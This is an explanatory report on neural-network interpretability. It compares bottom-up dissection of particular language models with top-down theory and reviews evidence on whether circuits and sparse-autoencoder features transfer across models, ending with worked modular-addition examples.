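# Bottom-up and top-down routes to understanding advanced AI, and whether the study of particular language models yields a theory of architectures

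## What are the bottom-up and top-down routes?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends more on millions or billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted than on rules that a person wrote. Engineers can run one without knowing how it reaches a given answer, and interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to find out. Researchers disagree about where to start. Those who take the bottom-up route study a particular trained network, work out what its parts do, and expect much of what they find to hold for other networks. Those who take the top-down route doubt that the parts will make sense without a general theory, so they begin from principles about agents, concepts, data or learning and try to derive what trained networks should contain.

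The choice between the routes matters partly because companies replace their language models every few months, and a fact about one model is of little use if it isn't true of the next. Researchers on both routes would therefore like an architecture-level theory, which would let them predict, without inspecting each network, what any network of a given design, trained in a given way, will learn.

### Training, weights and activations

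A network's architecture is its design before training. It fixes the sequence of mathematical steps but leaves open the numbers inside them, which are the weights, or parameters. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, add three more ingredients: a dataset, a task in the form of a numerical score, and a learning rule that changes the weights in response to the score. In its simplest form the rule is

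θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network performs badly. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss, and η sets the size of the step. Training begins with random weights and repeats the step many times. If the dataset contains "the cat sat on the mat" and a language model gives "mat" a low probability after "the cat sat on the", the next step shifts the weights to make "mat" slightly more likely.

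Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. A trained network's weights are fixed, but its activations change with the input, so a recipe and a contract produce different ones. Researchers can record all the weights and activations, along with every step of training. Simon and colleagues therefore attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity rather than opacity. The equations are known, but they describe billions of interacting quantities.

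### Transformers and attention heads

Most large language models are transformers. Their input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they assign a probability to every possible next token given the ones before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents the design as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. In every layer, a block of attention heads and then a feedforward block add to that vector, and the total after the last layer determines the probabilities.

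Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At position i, a head adds to the stream

Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W, summed over every position j up to and including i

where x(j) is the vector at position j, a(i,j) is the share of attention that position i gives to position j, and W is a matrix of weights that determines what the head carries across. The shares add up to one, and the head computes them by comparing the vectors at the two positions. In "the keys to the cabinet", for instance, a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", where the model needs it to predict "are". The feedforward block works on one position at a time, through units called neurons, each of which responds when the vector matches a certain pattern.

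Each head and feedforward block adds its output to the original vector, so Ferrando and colleagues can rewrite the final score of any candidate token as a sum, with one term for each head, one for each block and one for the original vector. A researcher can then ask which head contributed directly to the score of "are". Much of the work of dissecting language models starts from questions like this.

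### Features, circuits and induction heads

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Neurons are a natural place to look for features because the feedforward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to mean something on their own. In a purely linear part of the network, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, one could rotate all the vectors and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing any output, so no single coordinate is special. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions, which are fixed combinations of many coordinates. Simon and colleagues list the idea that features correspond to directions among the assumptions that interpretability relies on and that theory should formalise or challenge.

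Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. To work around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the network they are studying. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. For any one input, nearly all the weights in the sum are zero. For a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the few directions with nonzero weights might be ones that a reader would label "Paris" and "tall structures". *On Optimism for Interpretability*, a blog post from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents such directions as representations of concepts, though someone still has to work out which concept each direction represents.

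A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example uses only two attention heads to complete repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace, and "Ada" appears again some lines later. A previous-token head has already recorded, at the position of "Lovelace", that the preceding token was "Ada". In a later layer, an induction head matches the new "Ada" against such records, attends to "Lovelace", and makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token.

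People disagree about how much the name "induction head" explains. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one participant denied that models contain any heads that induction explains well. The participants agreed on a test that disables a head by replacing its output with its average, then substitutes a few lines of code that do strict induction. The measure is how much of the lost performance comes back, which they estimated at 10 to 20 per cent based on earlier experiments by one side. A defender of the concept replied that the heads probably perform many looser variants of induction, and that finding any recognisable structure was more than one might have expected. The same doubt arose about a neuron that responds to French text, which may do something more specific that is useful only when the text is French.

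### A claim about one network and a claim about all of them

"Head 5 in layer 3 of this model copies names" is a statement about a model instance. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training dataset. A real statement of this kind comes from Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Cody Rushing, who concluded that head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, suppresses copying, meaning that it lowers the score of a word from earlier in the text that the model was about to repeat. They tested the account on ordinary text, not just on chosen examples, and it recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect on the loss. A more exact version of the account recovered only 30 to 40 per cent. This is a thorough description by the standards of the field, though it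 covers only one head in one model.

By contrast, the statement "any transformer trained on text will form heads that copy names, at about this point in training" fixes the architecture and the kind of data but lets the initial parameters vary. It is a prediction about networks that nobody has examined or even trained. An architecture-level theory would have to take this form, but it could not rest on architecture alone. A transformer trained on protein sequences has no names to copy, so the theory must also specify the data, the task and the learning rule.

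A head's position in one model doesn't carry over to a general statement about the architecture. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so their order makes no difference, and Trott points out that there is no intrinsic reason for the head in a given position to do the same job in two networks, even if they share the same architecture and data. A head's function can carry over, and perhaps so can the point in training when it emerges. In the four smaller sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, Trott found that heads attending to the immediately preceding token emerged after about two billion tokens of training text, across different random starts. This is the right kind of regularity, but it is not yet a theory because it doesn't explain why the heads emerge at about two billion tokens.

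### Where each route begins

Most bottom-up work on language models is called mechanistic interpretability. The dialogue defines the field as matching low-level components to parts of algorithms people can understand, then working upward. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) attributes three main assumptions to it: features are the basic unit of analysis, weights connect features into circuits, and features and circuits recur across models (the universality hypothesis). Without the last assumption, researchers could not extend an explanation of GPT-2 to other models.

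Some researchers prefer to work bottom-up because they distrust theory. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) notes that Chris Olah, a founder of the field, recommended studying models "without a priori theories". The paper argues that bottom-up work also makes assumptions, and that unexamined ones can lead to false understanding and to claims that do not generalise. The choice of what to count as a part is one such assumption.

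The top-down route starts with theory. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, asks in *The Plan* (2023) which structures in an environment many different trained or evolved systems would come to use as internal concepts, and how those structures would appear inside the systems. He thinks people chose neurons and directions in activation space as units because they are easy to measure. In his view, a theory of abstraction should identify the right units before anyone looks for them.

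Such work produces mathematical results rather than circuit diagrams. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about an environment but may use different hidden variables to do so. They derive conditions under which one reasoner's variables can always be expressed in terms of the other's. Variables that meet these conditions are called natural latents. Roughly, the parts of a system are independent of one another once a natural latent is known, and the latent can be recovered from each part alone. For example, an observer who knows the temperature of a gas at equilibrium learns almost nothing more about one sample by measuring a distant one, and can recover the temperature from either. The set-up doesn't involve transformers, and in *The Plan* (2025) Wentworth proposes to check the mathematics against ordinary physical systems,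 so the feedback need not come from neural networks either.

Other top-down researchers start from learning instead of concepts, and try to use the equations of training to calculate what a network will learn. They have little in common with Wentworth in method or audience, but both work top-down because they make a general claim before inspecting any particular network.

### Other uses of the same labels

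Researchers use "bottom-up" and "top-down" in several incompatible ways. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divide the field by the scale of what is studied. They call work on neurons and circuits bottom-up, and they call work on representations (patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons) top-down. They take the contrast from neuroscience, where one school explains thought by connections between cells and another by the collective states of many cells. Part of their case is that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they consider incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. They still want both kinds of research.

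Their method shows how much this usage differs from the one adopted above. To find a network's representation of honesty, they give it prompts that call for honest and dishonest behaviour, record the activations, and fit a simple linear model that picks out a direction. They measure this direction in a particular network rather than derive it from a principle, so researchers would have to test whether another network has a similar one. By the order of work, representation engineering therefore belongs to the bottom-up route, as the study of circuits does, even though it starts from large patterns rather than small parts.

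Simon and colleagues, who are theorists, use the two terms almost the other way round. They call a theory bottom-up when it starts from first-principles mathematics, which this report calls top-down. They call a theory top-down when it starts from an observed regularity and tries to explain it. Such work is closer to this report's bottom-up route because it begins with measurements on trained networks, but it uses aggregate quantities such as the loss and seldom takes a network apart.

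The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, serves as an example of both routes. In a talk, *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou offers it as a model of top-down understanding because it predicts how a gas behaves without reference to its particles. In a part of their paper that they class as bottom-up, Simon and colleagues cite it as a law that physicists derive by letting the number of particles go to infinity.

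Even people who follow Zou's division do not always classify methods as he does. His talk puts saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected an answer, under bottom-up. *UniCog* (2026) claims to follow his division but puts saliency maps under top-down. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that the boundary often blurs in practice, since researchers using either approach study neurons and representations.

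"Top-down" and "bottom-up" also have a narrower use, for two ways of explaining a single network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the top-down approach is to list candidate algorithms and then test them against the network, while the bottom-up approach is to let an explanation emerge from activations and attention patterns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "reverse engineering" and "concept-based interpretability". Both approaches study a particular trained network, so both belong to the bottom-up route described here. The term "mechanistic" is also ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses of it, from a strict demand for causal claims to a name for all interpretability research.

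### What "convergence" can mean

People who say that interpretability is converging may have any of three questions in mind, and the evidence for each is different.

One question is whether separately trained networks end up with similar features, circuits or representations. This question is about the networks themselves, and would have an answer even if nobody practised interpretability. Simon and colleagues cite much evidence for similar representations across architectures and datasets, but add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

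If the results of either route are settling into a stable theory, later findings should refine earlier ones instead of replacing them, and different research groups should agree on what the units are. The argument over induction heads illustrates the lack of a settled account. Both sides accepted that the heads do something like induction but disagreed about whether that explains them. Theorists have a similar problem. Simon and colleagues report that the solvable models that go beyond linear approximations each capture part of learning, and that no unified framework has emerged.

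Theory and dissection may not arrive at the same account. The clearest evidence that they do would be a mechanism that someone derived on paper and someone else then found in a trained network. Simon and colleagues hope for a partnership like the one between physics and biology, but they expect a mathematics of training to be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. Theory and dissection might therefore agree about how fast the loss falls but provide no shared account of how a network represents honesty or French.

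One of these answers can be yes while another is no. Every transformer might contain the same mechanisms while researchers remain unable to describe them. Or researchers might reach a stable and correct account of GPT-2 that fails for every other model. Similarity between models matters most of the three, because the bottom-up route cannot generalise without it and Wentworth's search for shared concepts also assumes it. A theory of training could still work without it, provided it predicted how networks with different designs or different data would differ.

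## Why would a finding in one model hold in another?

The bottom-up route relies on the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) contains its best-known statement. The paper presents the hypothesis as a deliberately strong guess and compares it with the claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, but his claim that cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong.

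### The universality hypothesis

The evidence in 2020 came from networks that classify images. In one called InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and others that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. The second kind helps to locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They found both kinds in three networks of other designs (AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and saw similar low-level features in networks trained on a different set of photographs. Researchers already agreed that the first layer of an image network learns to detect edges and stripes, and Olah and colleagues saw no reason why the similarity between networks should stop at that layer.

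They called this evidence anecdotal, because two neurons in different networks can respond to many of the same images and still do different things. For instance, a fur detector and a dog body detector would both respond to most pictures of dogs. They thought a proper test would first establish what a feature is in each of several networks, then show that the same pattern of weights builds it in each. They had not done this, and they left open whether a few simple visual features were typical or exceptional.

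Olah and colleagues also described what researchers should do if the hypothesis is true, false or partly true. If it is true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a few models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. Olah and colleagues compared this case to a world in which every species has an unrelated anatomy, where biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. If the hypothesis is partly true, some lessons would carry over and others would have to be learned again for each model.

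Motifs, the term Olah and colleagues use for abstract patterns that recur in many circuits, help illustrate the in-between case. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways, then combines them into a neuron that responds to either. A language model doesn't need a dog-head detector, but it might still handle two cases separately and then merge them. Olah and colleagues thought that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. If so, the bottom-up route could produce general knowledge even if few particular circuits recur across models.

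### Why networks might learn the same things

Most large language models train on huge, heavily overlapping collections of text, which contain much the same languages, facts and turns of phrase. If a regularity in that text makes the next word easier to predict, training pushes all of these models toward learning it.

Language models also all train on the same task, at least at first, which is predicting the next token. Trott uses this to suggest which mechanisms are most likely to recur. His main example is induction heads, which keep track of earlier tokens. They work with the same units that the model reads and predicts, and this is useful for almost any text. He is less confident about mechanisms that researchers define in advance using abstract human concepts, because the training task may not require them.

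Finally, the networks learn in a similar way. The usual learning rule reaches some solutions more easily than others, and it should reach the same ones easily in two networks with the same architecture.

These reasons make it likely that two models will both learn a useful ability, such as telling French from English, but they are weaker grounds for expecting both to use the same method. If several methods work equally well, the random starting weights may decide which one a network learns. Trott lists the initial weights among the things that can change a model's mechanisms, along with its size, its depth, and the amount and variety of its training data.

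The question has become more urgent since 2020. Olah and colleagues worried about models that change every year, but leading companies now sometimes replace their best models within weeks, and a careful analysis of one model can take longer than that.

### Whether one well-understood model would be enough

Some interpretability researchers think people worry too much about whether the field's methods are tied to one architecture. They argue that the hardest step is to understand any one system that produces fluent language, since nobody knows how to write a conventional program that speaks English or how GPT-2 does it. Understanding a second such system should therefore be much easier. On this view, understanding an image network doesn't count as the first step, because image networks seem much less capable than language models.

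This argument is about know-how, so it could be right even if the two models share no circuits, as long as the ideas that worked on the first also help with the second. It is hard to test until someone has understood a first model.

People who want methods that work on any architecture often want them because advanced AI may not be a language model. If it isn't, years of work on language models would produce an understanding of systems less capable than the ones that matter most. They accept that some of the work would still transfer, but would rather discuss how much each kind transfers than assume that all of it does. Others want general methods because a method that works on several architectures is more likely to have found the algorithm that the network learned, while one that depends on the details of a single architecture may be detecting those details.

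Another reply is that safety may not require anyone to understand every model. One interpretable model at each level of capability might be enough, if there is a good enough case for using it instead of its rivals. Nobody needs to understand GPT-4, for example, if an interpretable model can do the same work. Transfer between rival models would then matter much less. Findings would still need to transfer between levels of capability, because researchers would have to interpret a new model each time capabilities advanced and would want to reuse what they had learned. The plan also depends on companies agreeing to use the interpretable model even when another is cheaper or already in place.

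Trott argues that researchers would need a theory of what makes two models alike even if software could find the circuits in any new model within hours. They could then run the software on each model instead of extrapolating from old ones, but they would still need shared terms to compare the many models it described. He also treats the ability to generalise as a sign of scientific progress, whether or not it saves time.

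Relying on automation also has practical limits. Later experiments show that an automated tool can report different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model, so its users need to know which differences matter before they can compare its output for two models. Such tools also cannot examine a model that does not exist yet. A company deciding how to train its next model would need a prediction, which would require something closer to an architecture-level theory.

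### What "the same mechanism" means

Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 and want to know whether another model has it must first decide what would count as finding it there. Trott proposes five axes along which mechanisms in two models might correspond. He borrows the approach from neurophysiology, where researchers compare types of cell by their function, connections, timing and the genes they express, even though no two brains are wired identically.

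| Axis | What the two mechanisms share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What they do | Both models have heads that copy names |
| Developmental | When they form in training | The heads appear after about two billion tokens in both |
| Positional | Where they are in the network | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both |
| Relational | How they interact with other parts | The heads take their input from previous-token heads in both |
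| Configurational | Their geometry | The heads' weights occupy the same region of the space of possible weights in both |

Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum and probably the only strict requirement. Two circuits that do the same job can count as the same even if they form at different times or in different layers, just as different animals have evolved different ways to do the same thing. The other axes provide further evidence. Matches on several of them make a coincidence less likely, and a mismatch on one lets researchers ask what about the models explains it. Induction heads do well by this standard, since earlier studies found that they match on every axis except the configurational one.

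Trott examined two of these axes, timing and position, in his experiment on the Pythia heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. Even small models should find such heads useful. He took nine random seeds, which are separate training runs from different random starts, for each of the four sizes, which range from 14 million to 410 million parameters. He gave each model sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training and calculated a score for every head:

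R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ a(i, i−1), summed over positions i from 2 to n

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence and a is the share of attention, as before, so a head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

At all four sizes, each model's highest score began to climb near step 1,000, or about two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 per cent of the variation and put the start of the climb between steps 512 and 2,000. Larger models started a little earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher scores. The average correlation between the trajectories of two runs was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes.

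Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, they tended somewhat to form in the middle layers, but agreement was low overall. Trott summarizes these heads as systematic in when they appear but not in where.

The models do agree on timing, but this is a modest form of transfer. Any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and then level off will be highly correlated, so the correlation of 0.95 adds little to the finding of a common onset. All the models trained on the same data, with the same number of tokens in each step, so the experiment can't show whether the onset depends on the architecture, the text or the training schedule. Trott chose this narrow comparison because he reasoned that findings that don't generalise between near-identical models are unlikely to generalise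 anywhere.

The experiment also leaves out the functional axis, even though Trott considers it the essential one. He measured which tokens the heads attend to, but did not disable the heads to see whether the model's predictions depend on them. A head can attend to the preceding token without passing on anything that later layers use.

A causal effect can also carry over to new cases when the obvious explanation of it is wrong. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Removing 12 neurons he had selected reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while removing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Removing the selected neurons had a similar effect on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital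 questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly constant, so the model seems to depend on a steady signal with no detectable connection to any particular capital, rather than on a mechanism for recalling capitals.

### One behaviour, many circuits

Comparing circuits between models would be simplest if each model had exactly one circuit for each behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It might check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it might check separately for the first input without the second and the second without the first,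 and output 1 if it finds either.

Méloux and colleagues searched through the possible subnetworks, ran each one by itself, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each of these subnetworks as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps, so that changing the neurons had exactly the effect that changing the step would have. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another, but all meet the usual criteria.

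The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. This is relevant to language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks, but it isn't enough to show that explanations of those models are unique.

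Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This reply is reasonable for someone interested in a single network, but it is less helpful for transfer, because two explanations that fit one network equally well may imply different things about the next. If a network could be using either XOR algorithm, researchers don't know which one to look for in other networks. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the matter either, as Méloux and colleagues see little reason to dismiss a rival because it uses one more neuron.

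They acknowledge that large transformers may not behave like tiny networks, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. Evidence from real language models has since partly confirmed their concern. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a standard task in which GPT-2 must supply the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with everything else switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct connections across both. Each set chose the right name every time. Removing either one from the otherwise intact model reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, close to chance.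 By the usual tests, researchers would have taken either set for *the* circuit for the task.

Chen and colleagues also found a working set of three connections. They could remove any one of the three and still find another set that worked, so no single connection was essential. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid circuits. But their search shows what a subset of GPT-2 can do when everything else is switched off, which may not be what the whole model does. The penalty also pushes the search towards unusual solutions that other methods might never find.

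Yavuz found a milder form of the same thing at the level of neurons. He used two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. In models from three families, he copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question into the full question, which usually made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar"). He then tried all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the threshold for "unsure" after seeing some of the results. The same 12 neurons also worked when the question was rephrased but had much weaker effects on other questions, so a finding about particular neurons may not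 transfer far even within one model.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models a copying task and varied only how common the words were. An automated method found 75 circuits, whose connections varied with word frequency and between repeated runs at the same frequency. These differences did not seem to affect what the circuits did. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and the researchers could swap internal representations between the two conditions. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished between the rules.

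Chen and colleagues found almost no overlap, and Makou and colleagues found a shared core, but the two results may be compatible. Makou and colleagues ran an ordinary search several times and compared the results, whereas Chen and colleagues forced their search to avoid what it had already found. A model might have a core that ordinary searches reliably find but that the model does not need. Both papers suggest that, when comparing models, two different circuit diagrams are weak evidence of two different mechanisms, because the same model can yield both. Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit under every condition and keeping the connections that recur across runs.

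The level of description also affects whether a finding appears to hold in another model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, with circuits made of individual neurons, in five models from three families. The component circuits were consistent across examples of the same task, but circuits for different tasks used largely the same blocks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from example to example. Comparing models by their components could therefore show agreement that has little to do with the task, while comparing them by neurons could miss real agreement.

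Some of the variation may also be real. Most methods return one circuit per task, which assumes that a model handles every example the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) drops this assumption by first grouping examples that the model seems to process similarly. Circuits from different versions of a task sometimes overlapped little and worked poorly on each other's examples, which suggests that one model can use several mechanisms for what people call one task. Researchers comparing two models would then have to match several mechanisms in each.

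### One model, many dictionaries

Features raise a similar difficulty, because the sparse autoencoders used to find them also start from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. Each autoencoder lists its features in an arbitrary order, so they matched the two sets one-to-one, maximizing the average similarity between partners. They did this twice, once for the directions that detect features and once for the directions that write them back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

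Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. Llama 3 8B, a larger model with a dictionary of 131,000 features, had 30 per cent shared. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary usefully divides up a model's activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise advises researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximation and to report how stable its features are across seeds.

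The severity of the problem depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older design that penalises the total activation. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design is more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. They also found that overlap increased with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritise consistency, and report that TopK autoencoders can reach a consistency score of 0.80 with suitable choices. This score is an average correlation between matched features, so it cannot be compared directly with the 30 and 42 per cent figures, which are shares of features above a threshold.

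In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred. Most features recurred in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average rate was about 75 per cent. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them from the reconstruction worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower firing rate.

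They also found that although the unstable features' individual directions changed from seed to seed, together they covered much the same region of the activation space. In roughly the same way, one surveyor might record positions by distance north and east, and another by distance north-east and north-west, yet both would describe the same ground. If this is the main cause of the disagreement between dictionaries, then the model's structure is stable and the autoencoder has several equally good ways to describe it. This is less certain for larger models, because the main experiment used GPT-2 and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as models and dictionaries grow.

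Both results change how to interpret a comparison of features between models. If two dictionaries for the same Pythia model share 42 per cent of their features, a similar figure for two different models would not show that the models differ. Comparisons between models should instead be judged against the agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds on one model. A feature missing from the second model's dictionary may still be present in the model, and researchers could check by looking for the region of activation space it belongs to or by training several more dictionaries.

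## What do fully understood small networks show?

When two analyses of a language model disagree, nobody can look up the right answer. Researchers have therefore put much effort into tasks simple enough for them to work out nearly everything a network does. One popular task is addition modulo p, ordinary addition that wraps round to 0 on reaching p, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 5 = 1, because 8 is one more than 7. The network receives two numbers, a and b, scores each of the p possible answers, and predicts the one with the highest score. There are only p² possible questions, so researchers can check every one. They also already know the mathematics of the task, which helps them recognise the network's method in its weights.

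### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

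The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). The whole number k is a frequency, which sets how far round the circle each step from a to a + 1 goes. The attention heads and feedforward block then combine the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

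sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

With x = 2πka/p and y = 2πkb/p, the result is the point for a + b. The wrapping needs no extra step, because a full turn leads back to the start. The last weights compare this point with the point for each candidate answer c, which gives

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k that the network uses

Every cosine in the sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

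With p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5, the right answer, c = 1, scores cos(2π · 7/7) = 1.00. The answer c = 2 scores cos(2π · 6/7) = 0.62, as does c = 0, and the other four scores are negative. One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but the margin is small. If the network also uses k = 2, the right answer scores 2.00 and the scores of c = 0 and c = 2 fall to 0.40, because neighbours on the first circle are further apart on the second.

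Nanda and colleagues' network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A formula with one adjustable coefficient per frequency accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's scores, of which there were about 1.4 million, one for every combination of a, b and c. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell by about four-fifths. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Few findings about language models explain a model's behaviour nearly this fully, and the account of the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 does not.

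### A second way to add

A small change to a network can change the method it learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, along with a version with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. They concluded that the ordinary network used the rotation method, which they named the Clock, and that the network with constant attention used a previously undescribed method, which they named the Pizza.

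Both methods start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle, in the direction halfway between them or directly opposite. The feedforward block then has to double the angle of the midpoint to get the angle of a + b. It can do this without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and its neurons can easily compute absolute values. The score for one frequency becomes

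score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with k = 1, it is |cos(−2π/7)| = 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1.00, and c = 2 scores 0.39 instead of 0.62. The right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the score carries very little information.

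This can be seen by taking different pairs that all sum to 1 modulo 7 and calculating the score of the right answer:

| Inputs | Clock, any k | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 | Pizza, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 2 and 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

A Clock gives the right answer the same score for every pair (a, b). The score a Pizza gives it depends on a − b, though a pair that scores badly at one frequency does better at another. Zhong and colleagues saw this in their network with constant attention, which got only 32.8 per cent of sums right when they kept only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. The ordinary network got every sum right with three.

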